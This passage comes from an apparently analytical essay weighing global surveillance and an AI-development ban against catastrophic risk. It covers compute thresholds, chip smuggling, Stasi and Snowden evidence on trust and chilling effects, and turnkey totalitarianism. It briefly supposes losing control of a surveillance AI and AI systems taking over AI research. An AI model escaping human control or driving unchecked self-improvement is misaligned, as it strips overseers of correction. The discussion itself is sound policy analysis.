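Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposes something much milder in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His law would have five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve AI, and control over the overall pace of development. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

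Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. His rules would apply to a few companies that already know a lot about their own training runs. The evaluators would intrude on those companies about as much as new colleagues do, and nobody would need to search for hidden chips. Even so, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

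These rules would be easy to enforce because they require much less. They would slow the leading American companies, but they wouldn't stop a foreign government or a group small enough to escape the law. Someone who thinks a single superintelligence anywhere would kill everyone will find them inadequate.

### The same model, with fewer chips

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and data, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach the same level of ability. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number needed falls threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which compares many models on a common scale, estimates a faster fall. The rate at the end of 2026 is uncertain, so the table also shows the effect of a tenfold yearly fall.

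| Operations a dangerous model needs | H100s for a one-year run | Time until then, if the need falls threefold a year | Time until then, if it falls tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 32,000 | Now | Now |
| 10²⁶ | 3,200 | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10²⁵ | 320 | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 10²⁴ | 32 | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 10²³ | 3 or 4 | 8.4 years | 4 years |

These figures are easy to confuse with a more dramatic one for the cost of using AI. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI, falls about 13-fold a year. Its example was the price of answering each question on a science test. That price depends on the cost of running a finished model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or when developers use a large model to teach a small one. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the operations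 needed for training fall 13-fold a year.

Each step down the table makes a violation harder to find. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding 10,000 H100s, somewhat useful for 1,000 and no use for 100. Very small clusters would also be hard to detect from their power use, since three H100s use about as much electricity as a kettle. For clusters of 100 or fewer, police would depend more on sales records, informants and sting operations.

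How long it takes to build a verification system therefore matters a great deal. If it takes five years and the computing power needed to train a dangerous model falls threefold each year, about 130 H100s will be enough by the time the system is ready. If it falls tenfold each year, a single chip could then train the model in four months. Harack and colleagues allowed for rapid progress and for training spread over small data centres, and still thought verification could work. But they warn that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, so governments might have to control those as well.

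Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed about sevenfold. Another invention like that could use up two years of safety margin with little warning.

### Chips and models that have already escaped

A chip registry would have gaps from the first day. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 chips, if gathered together, would be enough for three simultaneous year-long training runs of 10²⁷ operations each. Gathering them would be conspicuous, and old sales records would help investigators trace many of them. But the problem continues, and on 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate hearing that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News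 reported.

Knowing where a chip is isn't enough either, because customers can rent it from another country. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Monitoring already extends to the people who rent chips, because applying such a rule requires finding out who the customers are and who is behind any shell companies.

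The rule also suggests that chips constrain AI development. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

Finished models are much harder to control than chips. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies. A model with a trillion weights can fit on a portable drive. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. In early December, the model ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

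Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using models like these. They hope to prevent large modifications, so the treaty limits further training to 10²³ operations. But 16 H100 chips, the most that anyone could own without monitoring, could reach that limit in 73 days. For small groups, this part of the ban would depend mainly on people obeying it and on informants reporting those who don't.

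### When would monitoring leave the data centre?

The draft treaty's limit for small machines would stop being adequate roughly when 16 H100 chips could train a dangerous model in a reasonable time. In a year, 16 H100s can do about 5 × 10²³ operations. If training a dangerous model initially takes 10²⁷ operations, the requirement would fall to that level in 6.9 years if it shrank threefold a year, or 3.3 years if it shrank tenfold. The authorities could respond by lowering the limit to eight chips, then four, but each reduction would bring more laboratories, small companies and eventually gamers under the rules.

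It could happen earlier if people learned to train a model across many small clusters in different places. Two thousand unmonitored clusters of 16 chips would add up to the 32,000 chips in the example. They would still cost about $1 billion, so governments are a bigger worry here than hobbyists.

Governments would have to start monitoring researchers much sooner. The number of operations needed to develop dangerous AI falls as researchers find better methods, so a government that wants to enforce the ban only at data centres has to restrict that research. This is why the treaty restricts research from the beginning. Finding a large secret research programme should be possible, but Scher and colleagues admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

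If existing models can do useful AI research, inspectors also have to check what people ask them to do in data centres that are otherwise legal. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter. By November 2026, Amodei wanted speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The earlier assumption now looks doubtful. AI companies already scan requests for attempts to make biological weapons, so looking for forbidden research would extend an existing practice. But it would subject millions of ordinary users to a search for something much harder to define than a weapon.

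### Would a temporary ban avoid all this?

Supporters of a ban can reasonably object that the table assumes research continues as usual. If restrictions slowed progress so that the requirement fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, it would take about 23 years to get from 10²⁷ to 10²³, instead of 8.4. At a factor of 1.2, it would take about 50. The restrictions would only have to slow the field as a whole, not stop every researcher, and most researchers would probably obey the law and find other work. A limit on training might also slow progress, because developers couldn't test new ideas on the largest models.

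A low limit also keeps the treaty effective for longer. If danger begins at 10²⁷ operations and the treaty bans everything above 10²⁴, the computation needed to build a dangerous model has to fall a thousandfold before anyone can build one within the rules. But nobody knows where the danger begins, so nobody knows how much margin there is.

A short ban could do without most of the research restrictions. Over 90 days, the longest wait Amodei suggests, the computing power needed to build a dangerous model would fall by about 24 per cent if it were falling threefold a year and 43 per cent if tenfold, which would hardly change who could build one. After a three-year ban, building one would still take about 1,200 H100s at the threefold rate, but only 32 at the tenfold rate. But unless governments had already built the capacity to halt development, as Barnett and Scher want, they would spend the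 first years of a ban finding chips and installing equipment.

Scher and colleagues don't expect a short ban to be enough. They think a five-year ban might reduce the risk substantially, but they want to be ready for one that lasts decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Over decades, the research restrictions would have to work well in every country with capable researchers, including those whose governments might be cheating.

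If the restrictions failed, governments would have to let the ban lapse or extend it to ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible, and they say it would be morally undesirable anyway. Their ban can avoid monitoring people's home computers as long as it keeps research slow, but they have no acceptable way to enforce it if research speeds up.

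## Is the protection worth its price, and when should it be built?

Scher and colleagues think it would be morally undesirable to monitor people's home computers, even to stop superintelligence. Whether they are right depends on how likely and how bad the disaster is, and on what the monitoring would do to people. The comparison looks roughly like this:

expected benefit = chance that the danger is real × risk the system removes × loss if disaster strikes

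expected cost = daily burden + added chance of lasting tyranny × loss under tyranny

Bostrom offers no verdict on the balance, and nobody has good figures for it. An example with guesses can still show which guesses matter.

### A worked example

Suppose the whole world adopts the Panopticon for 50 years. This example measures everything in years of good life and leaves out the financial cost, which Bostrom thinks lower crime would offset.

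| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance that a Type-1 danger appears which milder measures can't handle | 10 per cent |
| How much the system then cuts the chance of devastation | 50 percentage points |
| Loss if devastation happens | 1.2 billion deaths × 40 years each = 48 billion years |
| Daily burden | Each person would give up one day of life a year to be rid of the tag |
| Added chance of lasting tyranny | 1 percentage point |
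| Loss under tyranny | Life is a fifth worse for 8.3 billion people for 100 years = 166 billion years |

The benefit is 10 per cent of 50 per cent of 48 billion, or 2.4 billion years. The daily burden subtracts 1.1 billion years and the risk of tyranny subtracts 1.7 billion, so the system does slightly more harm than good. The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the net result in billions of years.

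| Assumption | Worse for the system | Net result | Better for the system | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the danger is real | 1 per cent | −2.6 | 30 per cent | +4.4 |
| Risk removed | 10 points | −2.3 | 90 points | +1.5 |
| Deaths in a disaster | 1.2 billion (unchanged) | −0.4 | 8.3 billion | +13.8 |
| Daily burden | A week a year | −7.2 | An hour a year | +0.7 |
| Added chance of tyranny | 10 points | −15.3 | 0.1 points | +1.1 |

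Over these ranges, the added chance of tyranny affects the result most, followed by the number of people a disaster would kill. With everything else unchanged, the system becomes worthwhile once the added chance of tyranny falls below about 0.76 percentage points. Nobody can distinguish a 0.5 per cent chance of tyranny from a 1 per cent chance, so the calculation can't show whether the system is worthwhile. A trial could at least measure the daily burden.

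The first assumption covers only dangers that milder measures can't handle. If chokepoints and better defences turned out to handle nine-tenths of the dangers now included, its figure would fall to 1 per cent, and the Panopticon would clearly be a mistake.

People who give great weight to future generations can almost ignore the daily burden and focus on the chances of extinction and permanent tyranny, because either could affect far more people than are alive today. If one disaster in ten led to extinction, the system would have a 10 per cent × 50 per cent × 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent, chance of preventing extinction. If the added 1 per cent chance of tyranny were a chance of permanent tyranny, and that destroyed half the value of the future, the expected loss would also be 0.5 per cent. Caring about the distant future therefore increases both the system's expected benefit and its expected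 harm, without showing which is greater.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound, and that the chance of a flaw in the argument may be much larger than the probability itself. This is a reason to distrust the Panopticon's designers if they claim, as they probably would, that the risk of tyranny is tiny. Suppose they calculate a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they have overlooked something, and the risk is 5 per cent if they have. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, or 500 times what they calculated. The same problem affects a promise that the police will miss only one attacker in 79,000.

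### What informers did to East Germany

Surveillance can do harm even if nobody breaks the rules. Bostrom worries that people who feel permanently "on the record" would become guarded and conventional. But he also thinks that effective surveillance might help people trust each other, since they would have less to fear from strangers.

East Germany provides some evidence about trust. In the 1980s, about 1 per cent of the population secretly informed for the Stasi on friends, neighbours and colleagues while keeping their ordinary jobs. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, studied how this affected people after Germany reunified in 1990.

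The Stasi might have recruited more informers in places that were already poor or rebellious, so simply comparing places with many and few informers could mislead. Lichter and colleagues instead compared counties on opposite sides of district borders. Each Stasi district office ran its own surveillance, so the number of informers could change sharply at a border, while the central government set nearly all other policies for the whole country. To isolate the effect of the district offices' choices, the researchers predicted each county's level of spying from the average in the rest of its district.

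They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the density of informers, which was more than a third of the average density, had these effects:

- Trust in strangers fell by 0.1 standard deviations.
- Monthly income fell by 84 euros.
- The share of time people spent unemployed rose by 1.4 percentage points.

People in heavily watched places were also less likely to be self-employed and less active in politics. Trust declined before incomes did, and lower levels of education seem to explain much of the economic damage.

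The loss of income is about 1,000 euros a year, several times the $140 that Bostrom supposes a freedom tag would cost. This understates the full effect, because the study compares more spying with less, and every part of East Germany had some.

A freedom tag would probably damage trust less than the Stasi did. The Stasi punished opinions and got people's friends to betray them, so it was sensible to be wary of friends. A camera that responds only to mass murder gives people no reason to suspect their neighbours, provided they believe it ignores everything else. More worryingly, the harm outlasted the Stasi. If a state switched off the Panopticon after 50 years, the damage to trust might persist too.

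### What people stopped reading

Watching people may also discourage them from legal activities, which lawyers call a chilling effect. American courts have been sceptical of this harm. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the chill people said they felt from army surveillance did not count as a concrete harm, and in 2013 it dismissed similar fears about the NSA as too speculative.

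Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested the idea by counting monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Partway through, in June 2013, newspapers began publishing the documents Edward Snowden had leaked from the NSA.

Views of the 48 articles immediately fell by about 30 per cent. Conflicts in Gaza distort that figure, because they sharply increased views of the article on Hamas in November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the fall was just under 25 per cent. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15 per cent of its views in the same month, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points that the general decline doesn't explain. Monthly views of the articles other than Hamas had been growing by about 41,000 each month before June 2013, but shrank by about 26,000 each month afterwards.

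Penney also found no significant change in views of articles less likely to worry anyone, such as those about bridges and popular television series. The result was less clear for the closest comparison, articles about security agencies. Their views fell by about 19 per cent in one analysis, compared with 26 per cent for a selection of the terrorism articles. After a statistical correction, the figures were 7 and 25 per cent. The fall for security agencies was not statistically significant in either analysis, but the size of the chilling effect depends on the method. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have affected the results, since it probably made more people look up terrorism just before the leaks.

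This is decent evidence that some people avoided legal reading because they thought the government might be watching. Even a narrow mandate could have this effect, because people who don't know exactly what will trigger an alarm may avoid anything close to what is banned. In the case of pathogens, those people could include students who might have become virologists and scientists who would have designed vaccines. Surveillance could therefore weaken defences, such as vaccines, that might have made it unnecessary.

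### Reforms that began as crimes

Many reforms began with people breaking the law. In 1958 Richard and Mildred Loving married in Washington, D.C. and went home to Virginia, where marriage between white people and people of other races was a crime. Police entered their bedroom at night and arrested them. The Supreme Court heard their case and struck down all such laws in 1967. That same year, Parliament legalized sex between men in England and Wales, after generations of gay men had defied the ban. If the state had prevented every forbidden relationship, far fewer people would have seen that these relationships did no harm.

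This is a strong objection to enforcing every law perfectly, but a very weak one to enforcing a ban on mass destruction, because nobody needs to release a plague to find out whether the ban is too strict.

The objection is stronger under Bostrom's test, which puts an act on the list if a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of it. In 1958 Gallup found that only 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people. A government could easily have counted that as a very large supermajority against interracial couples like the Lovings. A 99 per cent threshold would have protected them, but only narrowly. A safer rule would also require that the act could cause enormous harm, for example by killing at least 100,000 people.

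Even a list like that might hinder reform if the state also banned preparations. If nobody could do biology at home, amateurs would have no way to show that most of it was safe. The draft AI treaty has a similar problem, because banning a line of research makes it hard to discover that it was harmless. Governments could reduce the problem by licensing supervised exceptions and letting each ban on preparations expire unless legislators renewed it.

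### Mapping dangerous technologies

Because so much depends on whether the danger is real, better evidence about it would be valuable. If that evidence moved the estimate in the worked example from 10 per cent to 1 or 30 per cent, the right decision would be much clearer. This is probably the best argument for Ćirković's proposal to map possible technologies in advance.

Ćirković compares the task to fixing a car. A driver whose car has broken down finds a mechanic who knows how the parts work together and which ones usually fail, rather than replacing every part or installing sensors on all of them. Ćirković wants a similar understanding of inventions, like the "tech trees" in strategy games that show which discoveries lead to which others. Researchers could start with exploratory engineering, working out what the known laws of physics allow before anyone can build it, and add patent analysis,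 surveys of experts and computer simulations.

Ćirković answers the objection that the map would be impossibly complicated by noting that people have often been wrong about what was impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte, for instance, thought nobody would ever discover what stars were made of. But such mistakes also show how bad people are at predicting science, which the mapmakers would have to do. They would also lack the experience of a mechanic who has seen hundreds of broken cars, because nobody has seen a technology destroy a civilization. A map might still be useful for technologies that are nearly within reach, though it would be least reliable for the surprises that worry Bostrom most.

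### Would surveillance create more attackers?

Ćirković also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism. He points out that the residual isn't a fixed set of people, so we can ask what leads someone to join it. In Liu Cixin's novel, Ye Wenjie comes to despise humanity after she watches Red Guards beat her father to death and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the people who want to destroy civilization. He hopes some of them would be fairly easy to win back, because their hatred began as a moral objection to cruelty.

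Fighting totalitarianism is worthwhile anyway, but it might not reduce the residual much, because people can join the residual for reasons unrelated to totalitarianism. In the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. RISE, a real group with similar motives, formed in Chicago.

Ćirković also warns of a vicious circle in which governments expand surveillance to stop attackers, the surveillance becomes oppressive and radicalizes more people, and governments respond with still more surveillance. The danger depends on how well the surveillance works. If it stops 99 per cent of attacks, it would have to multiply the number of attackers by 100 to cancel out its benefit. If it stops only half, doubling the number is enough. If one person in a million already belongs to the residual, surveillance doubles the number by driving one more in a million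 to join. The warning therefore applies much more strongly to a mediocre system than to an excellent one. A new system would probably be mediocre for its first few years, when people would also resent it most.

### Could a world surveillance state make things worse?

Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would increase the total risk of catastrophe. States have come closer than lone attackers to devastating civilization, and in Cambodia about a fifth of the population died under the Khmer Rouge. A ruler could use the Panopticon to find opponents and blame unpopular minorities for problems, and under a world government nobody could flee abroad. Bostrom accepts much of this, saying that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that if a sufficiently bad ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. These are good reasons to think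 that the loss under tyranny could be enormous. But the Khmer Rouge ruled without surveillance cameras, and these arguments don't show how much surveillance would add to the chance of tyranny.

Other parts of Tabarrok's argument apply even to well-meaning rulers. The Panopticon's AI would watch nearly everyone on Earth and could send armed officers after them, so losing control of it could itself be the catastrophe. A world government might also want the most destructive weapons, to stop regions from breaking away. Bostrom himself says a global institution could keep nuclear weapons to guard against anyone trying to rebuild an arsenal. Both dangers should be smaller if separate states ran more limited systems, but people could then exploit the country with the weakest one.

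Tabarrok also expects a surveillance state to suppress new technology because change threatens people in power. This is possible, but Bostrom wants invention to continue, and he thinks strong policing and global governance would make it safe.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticized Bostrom in *Democratising Risk* (2021), partly because an authoritarian state could take over the system he describes. According to Hobson and Corry's *Existential security* (2023), Cremer and Kemp also noticed that his argument confuses risk with security. Hobson and Corry use "threat" to mean a direct, looming danger, such as an army at the border, and "risk" to mean conditions that might lead to harm later. Governments traditionally claim emergency powers to deal with threats. If they also claim them for risks, emergency measures can spread everywhere.

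This seems right about one important difference. An army eventually goes home, but an emergency based on the possibility of dangerous inventions never has to end, because somebody could always invent another weapon.

Hobson and Corry also ask who gets to speak for "humanity". They fear that a global security elite would pursue the interests of powerful countries in humanity's name. Ćirković thinks they have misunderstood Bostrom, who proposes more extreme measures only for greater dangers. That is a fair reading, but somebody still has to estimate the danger. In the worked example, raising the estimate from 10 to 30 per cent turns a small net loss into a large net gain. An agency that both ran the Panopticon and produced that estimate would have an obvious reason to inflate it, so a separate body should produce the estimate.

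### Why not wait for the danger to appear?

Bostrom argues that a government that waits to build the system until it is needed might get too little warning, although waiting could spare it from building something that may never be necessary. He imagines a laboratory publishing a paper one week and a blogger explaining the next week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The government might then have only hours or days to act, but building something like the Panopticon would take years, and persuading people to accept it might too. Officials might also be unable to explain the emergency without spreading the instructions.

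The Cold War suggests that seeing a danger isn't enough, either. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

This rough calculation of how much preparation might help assumes a warning of between one day and 30 years, with each factor of ten equally likely. The table shows how often the warning would be too short.

| Time the government needs to get the system running | Chance that the warning is too short |
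|---|---|
| 10 years | 88 per cent |
| 1 year | 63 per cent |
| 30 days | 37 per cent |
| 1 day | 0 |

These figures reflect ignorance about the warning time rather than evidence, but they suggest that preparing in advance helps even if the system isn't ready to start immediately. Much of the early work, such as designing equipment and drafting laws, needn't involve watching anyone. But being able to start within one day instead of 30 would require people to be wearing the tags already, or to have cameras in their homes.

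### A system with the power off

Bostrom considers building such a system in advance and leaving most of it unused. He accepts that this would bring some of the harms of real surveillance. He calls it "turnkey totalitarianism" because someone could activate the system later.

He quotes an objection from Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy and surveillance. In a passage that Salon (2013) also reproduced, Sanchez imagines compulsory cameras in people's homes that the authorities activate only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to get rid of and too powerful if the wrong people ever controlled them. Sanchez therefore thinks people should ask whether having a system at all shifts too much power to the state, rather than whether officials are misusing it today.

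The objection is strong, and it also applies to the daily burden. Someone with a camera in the bedroom can't easily tell whether it is off, so a dormant system might have much the same chilling effect as an active one.

Easy access also tends to increase use. According to a phone-company employee quoted in Cato Unbound's *Architecture Matters* (2010), the company gave police a website for requesting the locations of phones and received 8 million requests in about a year, far more than its staff could have handled themselves. One investigation can generate many requests, so this doesn't mean that police tracked 8 million people. But the work of handling requests had limited surveillance, and the website removed that limit without any change in the law.

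Bostrom's best reply is that someone might still build a system later even if people refuse to build one now. After the first cities were destroyed, frightened governments might hurriedly build a much worse one. Building one carefully in calm times could prevent that, and so might reduce the overall risk of tyranny.

Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of leading to tyranny if a government builds it calmly, and a 20 per cent chance if the government builds it in a panic. Building it calmly in advance is then safer than waiting if the chance of such a panic is above 5 per cent. But officials in a panic could also strip the safeguards from an existing system. If that would lead to tyranny in 10 per cent of panics, building in advance is safer only if the chance of a panic is above about 10 per cent.

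Some safeguards would make this takeover harder by delaying the system's start. A government could, for example, keep the tags in warehouses and require a new vote before handing them out. If that took 30 days, courts and voters would have time to object, and people could refuse to put the tags on. But the same delay would leave the public exposed to any weapon that someone could build within the month, as in Bostrom's story about the blogger, where people would not yet have the tags.
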